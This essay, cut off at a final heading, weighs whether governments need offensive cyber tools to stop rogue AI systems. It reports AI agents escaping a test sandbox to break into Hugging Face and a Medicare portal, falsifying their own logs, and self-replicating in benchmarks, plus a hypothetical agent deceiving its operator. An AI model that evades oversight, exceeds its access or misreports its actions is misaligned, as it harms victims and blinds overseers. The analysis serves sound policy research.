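# Government Capability to Disable Rogue AI Systems as an Argument for Offensive Cyber Tools

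## What a rogue AI deployment is and why governments might want to disable one

A rogue AI deployment is a running AI system that acts outside its operator's control, or that criminals operate to do harm. Some researchers and officials argue that governments must be able to disable such a system themselves when its operator cannot or will not, and that they need offensive cyber tools to do so. These tools consist of software and prepared access for entering and affecting computers without their owner's consent. A takedown is an operation that stops a harmful system by seizing, disconnecting or altering the machines it depends on. Police forces have carried out takedowns against criminal networks for years. The proposal is new because it targets AI systems and because the tools for reaching them might work just as well against another country's AI laboratories.

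The word "rogue" has no settled meaning. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) applies it broadly, to systems that act outside human control or pursue goals humans did not intend. Fortune (2026) applies it to an agent that began deleting a Meta researcher's emails in bulk and ignored her instructions to stop. She cut it off herself, without government help. Bernard Montel of the security firm Tenable objects to the label. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* quotes him calling it "a dangerous way of deflecting blame", presumably from the company that built and ran the system.

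Loss of control is a situation in which human oversight no longer constrains what an AI system does. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted in Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), uses a stricter definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The Meta researcher's agent falls well short of that. Gruetzemacher also separates adversarial cases, where a system works against the people trying to stop it, from accidental ones, such as many agents interacting faster than anyone can supervise. An accidental case may need only an automatic cut-off installed beforehand. The argument for offensive tools mostly concerns adversarial cases and criminals.

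### What a running system needs

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing until somebody loads it onto a machine. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run it. Whoever owns or operates the hardware, such as a cloud company or data centre, is the host. To act on the world, the system also needs a network connection, credentials (passwords and keys that let it into accounts and services) and, if it rents its machines, money. Each of these requirements gives someone a way to stop it, but deleting the weights from one machine stops only the copy on that machine.

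Whether a developer can shut down a rogue agent depends largely on who holds the model's weights. Many agents send every step of their work to a model on the developer's servers, and the developer can stop them by closing an account. If the weights have leaked, or the developer has published them, a copy can run on hardware the developer doesn't know about.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, and the gap is easy to estimate. By the usual rule of thumb, training costs about six arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the numbers in the weights) for each token, or word fragment, of training text. Producing a token afterwards costs about two per parameter. With *N* parameters and *D* training tokens:

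training ≈ 6*ND* operations; running ≈ 2*N* operations per token

A training run therefore costs as much arithmetic as producing 3*D* tokens. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens that is 45 trillion, and a single copy writing 100 tokens a second would need about 14,000 years to get through them. (Agents read as well as write, and reading also costs computation, so the true figure is lower, perhaps much lower. The gap stays enormous.)

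Memory is usually the tighter limit on running a copy. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so thirteen of them can hold the weights, and two ordinary eight-chip servers have some memory to spare. Those servers fit in part of a rented rack, whereas training a model of that size occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months in buildings that are hard to hide. A system with ambitious goals would benefit from many copies, and according to Axios, strong systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull".

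### Three kinds of target

An escaped AI system runs on machines that its operator does not control or does not know about. Fortune reports that a Chinese AI agent secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, which is a small precursor of such an escape. When a system escapes, there is nobody to arrest or deter, but the operator probably wants it stopped and can supply logs and a copy of the weights for study.

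An AI system run by criminals does what its operators want. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a month-long operation that used Anthropic's model Claude to help take large amounts of data from several Mexican government agencies. The blog andmagazine, in *Part 2*, relays press accounts of an FBI alert about hackers who automate intrusions with an open-source AI framework; this evidence is third-hand and weak. Investigators can use criminals' bank accounts, suppliers and wish to stay out of prison against them. But criminals who have kept the model's weights can restart the system the day after a takedown.

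A rival national project is an AI programme that a competing state lawfully runs or backs and keeps under its control. By definition it is not rogue, but someone might call it that because its purpose alarms them or because it ignores safety rules they favour. The phrase "goals humans did not intend" does not specify which humans. Some cases are also borderline. For example, a national laboratory may lose control of a system that is still running in its own buildings, while its government insists that nothing is wrong. Outsiders would then face a system that is both out of control and part of a rival's national project.

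### What the tools consist of, and who uses them

Suppose an escaped model is running on a server in a foreign data centre, and the host does not respond. Access is the ability to enter that computer or network, and it may come from a stolen password, a bribed employee or a flaw in internet-facing software. An exploit is the code or technique that uses such a flaw to gain entry, or to turn an ordinary user's rights into an administrator's. Once the operator has access, the payload produces the intended effect, such as killing the process that runs the model, erasing the weights or cutting the machine's connection. The operator also needs a means of control, which is a channel for sending commands and learning whether they worked, preferably with a way to call the operation off. A single software update can fix the flaw that an exploit depends on. Gaining access to a well-defended network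 can take a long time, which is the reason for prepositioning, or gaining hidden access to a foreign network in advance for possible later use.

Police, intelligence services and armed forces can use the same code for different jobs. Police normally act under a warrant, within the issuing court's jurisdiction, and expect to justify their actions to a judge. Intelligence services enter foreign networks mainly to collect information unnoticed, and wiping a server would end that collection. Military units prepare to disrupt or destroy systems on a government's orders. The Australian Army Research Centre says the legality of operations with effects in other states generally depends on the nature and extent of those effects. It is warier of automatic "hack-backs" because the software itself would have to make complex legal and factual assessments. A government would be tempted to automate its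 response to a model that copies itself in minutes.

American policy has recently mixed these roles. A presidential memorandum of 12 August 2026 allows vetted private companies to conduct two kinds of cyber operations. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* distinguishes them as surveillance operations, which collect information from adversary networks, and effects operations, which disrupt or destroy systems and data. The companies work under federal control, and the memorandum prohibits operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

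The permitted targets are foreign criminal groups. Just Security reports that the definition covers any foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime against American interests, unless the group is an institutional part of a foreign government or operates wholly under a government's direction. Intelligence agencies must show the link to a government, or the group remains a permitted target. A private laboratory with state backing is neither part of a government nor wholly under its direction, so it falls outside the definition only because it commits no cybercrime. Whether an unintended break-in by one of its AI agents would count as a crime is a legal question that is no longer far-fetched.

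### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the argument for the capability runs as follows.

1. Rogue AI deployments will occur.
2. Their owners will sometimes be unable or unwilling to stop them.
3. Some will lie beyond legal reach.
4. A cyber operation could stop them.
5. The tools for such an operation must exist before the crisis.

Therefore governments need offensive cyber tools for disabling AI systems.

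It is now hard to dispute that rogue deployments will occur. TechRadar reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, including the July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *AI could breach government and business defenses in months, not years* (Regan, 2026) reports that an alliance of intelligence agencies warned in June that models able to overwhelm the defences of governments and businesses were months away. Particular claims still need checking. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that two senators cited rogue AI disrupting banking services in a letter of November 2026. The day before, the country's top homeland security official had blamed that week's technical outages on ageing computers. One of those outages affected banking at JPMorgan Chase, though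 it is unclear whether the senators were referring to it.

The incidents give much less support to the premise that owners can't or won't shut a rogue system down. OpenAI still ran the models behind its agents and could stop them once it noticed. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress, cites these incidents to argue for a kill switch, which works only if someone in charge of the machines is able and willing to press it. Stronger support would come from a case such as leaked weights running on a stranger's servers, or a host who takes criminals' money. Such cases are easy to describe and quite likely to occur. The law can't reach systems abroad because a court's orders stop at the border. Gruetzemacher expects that a system entrenched in several countries will force a choice between international coordination and violating other nations' sovereignty.

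The argument for offensive cyber tools depends on there being rogue deployments that a cyber operation could stop but that no developer, host or court could stop in time. Even if some deployments have helpless owners, some are beyond legal reach, and some could be stopped by a cyber operation, it does not follow that any single deployment meets all three conditions. It is unclear how many do, because the features that put a system beyond the control of its owner and the courts, such as many copies on many machines in many countries, also make it hard to disable by hacking. The best candidate is probably a system that runs in one or two known places under a hostile or indifferent host. Such a case is a real possibility, but it is much narrower than talk of rogue AI suggests.

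Exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, give some evidence of what officials would ask for. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions in which current and former officials and analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. The players first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading through networks worldwide. In all four sessions the players wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted a response plan written before the crisis. However, the scenario assumed the first three premises. The sessions show that officials would want such a weapon, but they don't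 show that one would work. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread that far.

### The emergency-shutdown proposal of July 2025

In an appendix to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) argue that authorities may need to shut down dangerous AI systems rapidly. Their examples are a data centre running a rogue autonomous AI, and an AI that a malicious actor is using for a large-scale cyberattack. Most of the paper concerns an orderly, coordinated halt to dangerous AI development. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risk from AI.

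Authorities would start by finding the hardware, for instance by tracing the system's IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. This would be easier if the system had reached only a few data centres that could be readily located and switched off. Barnett and colleagues concede that tracking it down could be "effectively impossible" if many copies were running on consumer machines or on a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Meanwhile, identity checks at cloud companies, banks and online job markets would make it harder for the system to spread and gather resources, and fail-safes in power grids and stock markets would limit the damage. For a system that has already spread widely beyond data centres, the paper's last resorts are shutting down parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic pulse weapons and "pervasive cyber weapons". A RAND study of global countermeasures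 considers similarly drastic options.

The paper mentions cyber weapons in only three words, as a subject for further research, in a list of measures that may not be technically feasible. It calls shutdown relatively straightforward for a system confined to data centres, which is true if somebody with authority over the building cooperates. It does not discuss an uncooperative foreign host, the case on which the argument for offensive tools most depends. The paper does say that the required technology must exist before anyone needs it, but its example is control mechanisms built into chips, and the next step it urges is international tracking of AI hardware. It can therefore be cited for the premise that shutdown capacity in general must exist before a crisis, but it gives very little support to offensive cyber tools in particular.

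### The main worry

If all five premises hold and remaining cases exist, the tool they justify has to defeat the host's defences, because nobody would need it if the host consented. It has to work on the chips, servers and management software that advanced AI systems run on. It also has to exist before the crisis, when nobody knows which system will escape or where it will run, so its builders will want it to be general. They will keep it secret, since a host who learns which flaw it exploits can fix that flaw. Such a tool can disable an AI system no matter who owns it, and most of what makes it dependable against an escaped model in a foreign data centre also makes it dependable against a rival national project in the same data centre.

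Even a government acting in good faith could respond wrongly if it misjudges who or what is behind an attack. In the RAND sessions, the players' choices depended on establishing this. They said that if China had launched the attack, it was an act of war, but if a rogue agent had, the United States would need China's rapid cooperation. Smith and colleagues report that the players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The same cyber operation against a Chinese data centre might help Beijing if a rogue agent was responsible, but be a wartime attack on China if Beijing was.

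Prepositioning makes matters worse, because a government that wants to act abroad within hours may need access to the network in advance. An engineer who finds a foreign government's hidden access to the machines that run her country's AI cannot tell from the code that it was meant for emergencies. Her government would have some reason to suspect planned sabotage, since strategists have openly proposed deterring rivals by threatening to sabotage their AI projects.

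One reply is that states with large cyber forces can already break into foreign servers, so a further tool adds little danger. If that is right, the tool also adds little capability, which makes the case for requesting it much weaker. A better reply would show separability, the degree to which a tool useful against rogue deployments can be kept from being useful against a rival national project. The exploits needed may have little in common with those for entering a national laboratory if the remaining cases run mostly on hijacked home computers, but the overlap could be nearly complete if they run in large foreign data centres.

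## Establishing that a system is rogue, who runs it and where

A government cannot choose how to stop an AI system until it knows whether the system is out of control, who runs it and where. The argument for offensive tools mostly assumes it has this knowledge. In two incidents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers, and OpenAI found out only later. The incidents show how hard this knowledge can be to get. They also test the argument's first two premises, that rogue AI deployments will occur and that their owners will sometimes be unable or unwilling to stop them.

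### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. The agents taking the test were not supposed to have internet access. But some of the tasks were probably impossible (198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model), and agents that got stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI dates their escape onto the internet to 8 July and their break-in at Hugging Face to 11–13 July.

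Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, then spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

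Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had already removed the intruder and rebuilt the affected machines but did not know which model was behind the attack. It could not even tell whether the model was hosted, meaning it runs on its provider's servers, or open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights. The company's staff had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used an open-weight model on its own machines to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. A government that expects to investigate such attacks quickly would likewise need a model ready to run on its own machines.

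OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity inside its research systems, and at 17:37 staff began stopping the test runs. They still had not connected this activity to the events at Hugging Face. The connection came on 20 July, when OpenAI asked for some stolen credentials to be revoked and learned that this had already been done, a detail the software developer Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. Neither company had worked out what had happened on its own, but they did so within a day of comparing notes.

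OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time in the nine days from 11 July to 20 July, because the models ran on its own systems. It began stopping the runs on the day of the alert, before it knew that Hugging Face was involved. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the model family mainly responsible, but they later found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July. So a developer with full authority over its own machines needed ten days from the first July alert that led to a shutdown to be sure it had found every copy.

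Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, and the on-call team advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that someone had taken over an internal software server, took it offline and closed the holes they knew about. Cyber tests resumed two days later.

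This is the closest the incident comes to supporting the second premise. For two weeks, OpenAI could have stopped the agents but saw no need to. But it misjudged evidence that no government had, so a government with hacking tools would have been in a worse position to decide whether to stop them. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for.

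It would also have been hard to say where the attack was coming from. The agents had taken over a customer's application at the cloud company Modal and launched part of the attack from there. They passed commands to hijacked machines through a public dataset on Hugging Face itself. A government tracing the traffic on 12 July would probably have reached these places first, and disabling them would have harmed bystanders while the models went on running at OpenAI. (The trail was not hopeless, since it did include that server name.)

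Even the people with the best access to the evidence had trouble establishing what the agents had done and why. The agents had looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see. The two accounts also differ on motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for answers to their tasks, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. A foreign government would have had to work from network traffic, without the agents' written reasoning that was available to both OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues.

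### The Medicare portal

The second break-in was smaller and took much longer to become known. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server and read non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

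Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts that the Australian government released to parliament to reconstruct what followed the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August, during a review of past runs. It told the government on 10 September, in an email to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

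The delay was 84 days by the dates usually given, 18 June to 10 September, or 83 if both dates are in Australian time, because the break-in happened early on 19 June there. OpenAI had not noticed the break-in for up to 54 of those days, and for at least 29 more it knew but had not told Australia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company says it wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

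By the time OpenAI knew, there was apparently nothing left to stop. The agent was internal, and OpenAI's email reported no sign that it had kept any access to the server. A takedown tool would therefore have been useless to Australia, because the government did not know about the agent until 10 September, when there was no longer a target.

Australia's response has focused on detecting incidents sooner. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems had missed the breach. In November his government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review whose findings it has not released. The headline of Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) says reporting will be required, but the recommendation it quotes is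 only to "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time.

Neither case gives the second premise much support, because OpenAI could have stopped its agents but didn't know that it should. However, OpenAI found both cases in its own records and disclosed them. A developer whose weights had been stolen, or that preferred to say nothing, would leave much less public evidence, so two disclosures from one company can't show that owners are rarely unable or unwilling to stop their systems.

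### Misuse of hosted and open-weight models

When criminals or spies use a hosted model, the provider can see their requests and close their accounts. The best-known example is GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group that used its model Claude for espionage in September 2025. That November, Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a few. Its operators told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, though some of the passwords it supposedly obtained did not work. The company spent about ten days tracing the operation, closing accounts as it identified them and warning the organisations affected.

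Anthropic did not need to know who the group was to close its accounts. Evidence of misuse was enough, whereas a government that wants to retaliate has to be right about the culprit. Outsiders still can't properly check the attribution to China, since Anthropic published little of the technical evidence, but closing the accounts was the right decision even if the attribution was wrong. The group lost only its access to Claude, and it could try again under new names or move to another model.

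A developer that has published its model's weights cannot recall the copies or stop someone from using them by closing an account, but a company that hosts the model may still be able to intervene. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malware that got its instructions from Qwen, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The malware reached Qwen through a service run by Hugging Face, which could have cut it off. Users are out of reach of both the developer and the host only if they run the weights on their own hardware, on hijacked machines or with a host that is unwilling to act.

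A month later the security firm ESET announced that it had found ransomware, which it named PromptLock, that used an open-weight model to generate its attack code and so did not depend on a commercial AI provider. This looked like an early example of the harder case. Researchers at New York University then explained that PromptLock was their prototype, which they had uploaded to a malware-scanning site during testing. ESET had initially said that it might be only a proof of concept, but even a competent firm with access to the program could not tell from the code that academics had written it.

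The second premise is therefore much stronger for open-weight models than for hosted ones. For open-weight models, the support comes mostly from how they work rather than from documented cases, because the campaigns that companies have described in most detail are ones a provider could observe. This is partly because a group running its own copy of a model has no provider to report on its activities.

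### Whether a system could copy itself

An escaped system could put itself out of its developer's reach by copying its weights to machines the developer does not control. It would have to get hold of the weights, move them out, obtain hardware, start the copy and keep it running.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested these steps separately in RepliBench, a set of 20 groups of tasks published in April 2025. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. The model could rent machines from a cloud company and copy weights out of weakly protected storage. It had more trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would survive efforts to remove them. By the end of 2025, the institute reported success rates of around 60% on its self-replication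 tests, up from about 5% in 2023.

These figures measure ability in simulated settings with fairly simple security. They don't show that a model would try to copy itself unprompted, or that it could complete the whole sequence against active defenders. Researchers at Fudan University reported a more alarming result in December 2024, when two open-weight models copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. But the weights were already on the machine, so the models didn't have to steal them. All of these results come from models much weaker than those OpenAI was testing in July 2026.

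The Hugging Face attack is more recent evidence, and better in one respect, because the agents faced a real company's defences. OpenAI says the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. Some of the skills this took would also help in stealing weights, but OpenAI describes no attempt by the agents to copy their own. They had no evident reason to, since they were trying to pass a test.

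The size of the weights would also have been an obstacle. One of the files the agents took was 731 megabytes. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at a terabyte, are about 1,400 times larger and would take more than two hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A developer watching its outgoing traffic would have a good chance of noticing, but this can't be relied on, since OpenAI failed to notice several days of forbidden internet use in July. An agent built on an open-weight model could download its weights from a public site instead of stealing them.

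### How the response depends on who gets the blame

The RAND exercises provide more information about attribution than about weapons. Smith and colleagues designed them for 10 to 16 players, and the four groups had 14, 13, 12 and 11 players. Each session had two turns, and players learned only in the second that uncontrolled AI agents had launched the deadly cyberattack.

If the players blamed China, they wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait, but they also wanted China's help in locking down networks against a rogue agent, and the two aims were incompatible. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. The players said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them act more aggressively. That is worrying because officials are most afraid of the next attack when they know least about the culprit.

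They did find some steps worth taking regardless of who was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and drones. A government can take these steps at home without naming a culprit.

The exercises are modest evidence. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts, and one session had only one official. The organisers also announced who was responsible after a week of game time, so the exercises show how much players cared about attribution but not how a government would establish it. OpenAI and Hugging Face needed nine days to do so, even though both are American companies with good reason to compare evidence.

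Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of his plan for responding to loss of control, though he calls them crucial and very challenging. He argues that a response should still work when both work poorly, and that catastrophic incidents will often be easier to detect than lesser ones. He is probably right about detection, since nobody would overlook a series of blackouts. But the RAND players knew of 26 deaths and still did not know who was responsible. A response that works without that knowledge has to be blunt, such as disconnecting a country's own networks, because breaking into a particular computer abroad requires knowing which computer it is.

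### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose that a government's monitoring turns up 1,000 suspicious AI deployments, of which 10 are actually rogue. It has a test that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990. The numbers are invented, but this would be a good test by most standards. The result is:

rogue systems flagged = 9

lawful systems flagged = 0.05 × 990 = 49.5

share of flagged systems that are rogue = 9 / (9 + 49.5) ≈ 15%

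The test flags about 58 of the 1,000 systems, and roughly 50 of those are lawful. Only 10 systems in this example are rogue, so a 5% false-alarm rate among the lawful systems produces more flags than a high detection rate among the rogue ones. If 100 were rogue, about two-thirds of the flags would be correct. With only 10, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for nine flags in ten to be correct.

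A second test helps a lot if it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. About 77% of the systems flagged by both tests would be rogue, but two of the original ten would be missed instead of one. Independence is hard to get, because two tests that both check for scanning, stolen passwords and odd traffic will both give a false alarm when a company has hired people to attack its own network.

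Many lawful systems look like this. ExploitGym, which tests how well models can hack, is one, and PromptLock was another. The resemblance can also lead investigators to mistake a rogue system for a lawful one. When OpenAI's staff investigated the alert of 27 June, they traced the activity to a hacking test, which gave them an innocent explanation for a warning that turned out to be serious. A government that made its test more sensitive to avoid missing such cases would normally get more false alarms.

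### When the flagged system is foreign and lawful

If a government mistakenly disables a lawful system at home, it can usually repair the mistake by calling the operator, restoring the service and paying compensation. If the system is abroad, the government has broken into another country's computers and damaged them because of a claim that the other side knows is false. It may also have interrupted service for other customers on the same servers. The victim will look for the flaw that let the government in, and may fix it. The other government may conclude that the claim about a rogue AI was a pretext for sabotaging its research, and it will be less inclined to cooperate when an AI really does go rogue.

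The 15% figure can be turned into a rough rule. Let *B* be the benefit of stopping a rogue system and *C* the cost of hitting a lawful one by mistake. Acting on every flag does more good than harm only if:

9 × *B* > 49.5 × *C*, or *B* > 5.5 × *C*

Supporters of the capability can fairly answer that *B*, the benefit of stopping a real rogue system, might be enormous. If a spreading system is killing people, stopping it justifies five or six mistaken takedowns. That argument is persuasive where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, but *C*, the harm from a mistaken takedown, may also be enormous when the target is foreign. A mistaken attack on a nuclear-armed rival's national AI project could start a conflict worse than the incident it was meant to end.

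The rule also compares acting only with doing nothing, but a government usually has other options. It can first ask the operator or the other state, which could clear up many of the false alarms with a few phone calls. Asking takes time and warns a guilty operator, so it is a poor idea with criminals. A rival state's answer is hard to interpret, because a denial may be a lie or a sincere mistake. On 15 July 2026, for example, OpenAI would presumably have told any caller that it knew nothing about an attack on Hugging Face. A caller who could cite the server name in Hugging Face's evidence would have had a much better chance of a useful answer. But a foreign laboratory would have to open its own records to confirm such a match, and it would be reluctant to do that for a government it suspects of preparing to sabotage it.

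## Stopping the system through its developer, host or power supply

Once a government has found a rogue AI deployment, it can often get the system stopped without hacking, because somebody already has authority over the software, the building or the power supply. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, describes six escalating steps: monitoring, revoking credentials, shutting down the model, shutting down the facility, disconnecting the network and cutting grid power. It considers only what American authorities could do about machines in the United States. A request for offensive tools has to rest on the cases where these steps, and their equivalents abroad, would not stop the system.

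### What the developer can do

The developer or the company that deploys the system is responsible for monitoring it, but monitoring fails if the system conceals what it is doing or nobody watches closely enough. The developer or a cloud company can also voluntarily disconnect the system and revoke its credentials, but this fails if the system holds passwords or accounts that no human knows about. Colgan and colleagues see early signs of both problems. Agents in tests may be able to evade monitoring, and some have already obtained and used credentials without their operators' knowledge.

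The developer can then shut down the model itself, but this fails if copies are already running on machines it doesn't control. When a developer cooperates, this step can cut off every customer, as happened with two leading models in June 2026. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month. The government had no kill-switch law and did not intend to cut off most of these customers.

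Companies are trying to make their own shutdowns faster. According to Axios, OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". For now, its staff must pause suspicious activity unless they can identify it as a false alarm within 30 minutes. That rule would not necessarily have stopped the hacking test behind the alert of 27 June, because the on-call team had an innocent explanation for the alert. Anthropic is concentrating on whether one AI system can reliably catch another committing sabotage. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product that blocks the credentials an agent needs, so a business can stop an agent it has deployed without waiting for the model's developer.

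All these arrangements work only if the company still controls the machines, the accounts or the credentials. They are probably the most useful protection against an accident like OpenAI's, but they can't stop a model whose weights somebody has copied and taken elsewhere.

### What the host and the network companies can do

A data centre's operator can switch off the machines whether or not the developer agrees. This fails if the operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised. A court order can compel an unwilling operator, though it takes time. Colgan and colleagues regard the courts as the realistic route to a shutdown when private firms won't act voluntarily.

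Authorities could also compel companies to cut the building off from the internet. They would have to reach the transit providers, which carry traffic between networks; the internet exchanges, where networks meet; and the colocation operator, which rents out space, power and connections to many customers in one building. A single missed connection can be enough to keep the system online. Colgan and colleagues consider the available legal powers ill-suited to the task, untested, or both.

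A small calculation shows why the number of companies matters. Suppose that a building has 20 outside connections, each run by a different company, and that each company obeys in time with a probability of 95%. If they act independently:

chance that all 20 obey in time = 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

With only two connections, the chance would be about 90%. A cooperative colocation operator can avoid the problem by unplugging one customer's cables. Compelled disconnection is therefore hardest when the operator refuses to help, which is when authorities would need it.

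### An agent on leased hardware

Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical but realistic case. A mid-sized firm licenses a leading developer's closed model, fine-tunes it (trains it further) for commercial cyber operations, and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a colocation data centre. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the agent or its hardware, so the developer can't shut the agent down.

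Over several weeks the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing relationship, so nobody has a full list of what to revoke. It starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the defenders. Meanwhile it feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

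In the example, monitoring, revocation and model shutdown all fail even though no human is hostile. But the agent is still running at a known kind of site, on machines that either the firm or the colocation operator could turn off if willing. The firm could end its lease or unplug the machines once it believed the victims. The operator could cut power to the leased racks, though it would have to trust strangers over a paying customer whose records look clean, and it might fear a lawsuit. A court order would remove that fear. Stopping the agent this way would take a judge who acts quickly and victims who can trace the intrusions to the right building, and neither requires offensive cyber tools.

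If the same racks are in a country whose courts won't intervene, an American judge can't make the data centre act. The firm may still cooperate voluntarily.

Colgan and colleagues consider only agents that could not quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere, and concede that pulling the plug is unlikely to work on an agent that can move faster than authorities can find it and issue an order. A cyber operation against one building would have the same weakness.

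### Cutting the power

Disconnecting a data centre from the grid is the least selective step, because it affects everyone who uses the building. The utility, the grid operator or the government would have to act. Colgan and colleagues call it at best a weak backstop and identify five ways a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty finding the machines, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties.

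The machines are hard to find partly because the sites that could run an advanced system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. Cutting power to the wrong building would disrupt that building's customers and leave the system running.

Backup power is a more mundane obstacle. In two recent events, data centres stayed in operation on their own power after losing their grid connection. That is what backup generators are for. Some new sites hardly use the grid at all. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count by the risk analysis firm Occam Edge of 12 projects that plan to use on-site power as their main supply, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity. When a small off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July, it ran on diesel generators instead. (An off-grid site still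 needs fuel, and somebody could stop the deliveries, but that would be slower than opening a switch.)

An agent that can read its own weights could use a day on diesel backup power to copy itself elsewhere. If the weights take up a terabyte, it could send about 11 copies in 24 hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and more than 100 at ten gigabits per second. The need for suitable hardware at the other end is a real constraint, but authorities would still have to disconnect the network before cutting the power.

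The legal obstacle is the most surprising of the three. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026), a report on the white paper, explains that American grid rules do not provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial customer because something inside its computers threatens people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually get a court order, but the agent could copy itself in the meantime. Officials might ignore the rules in a national catastrophe, but Colgan and colleagues are concerned with less extreme cases, in which a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware and officials still expect to answer for breaking the law. A legislature could remove this obstacle fairly easily, and doing so would be much less dangerous than building tools to break into foreign data centres.

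### The AI Kill Switch Act

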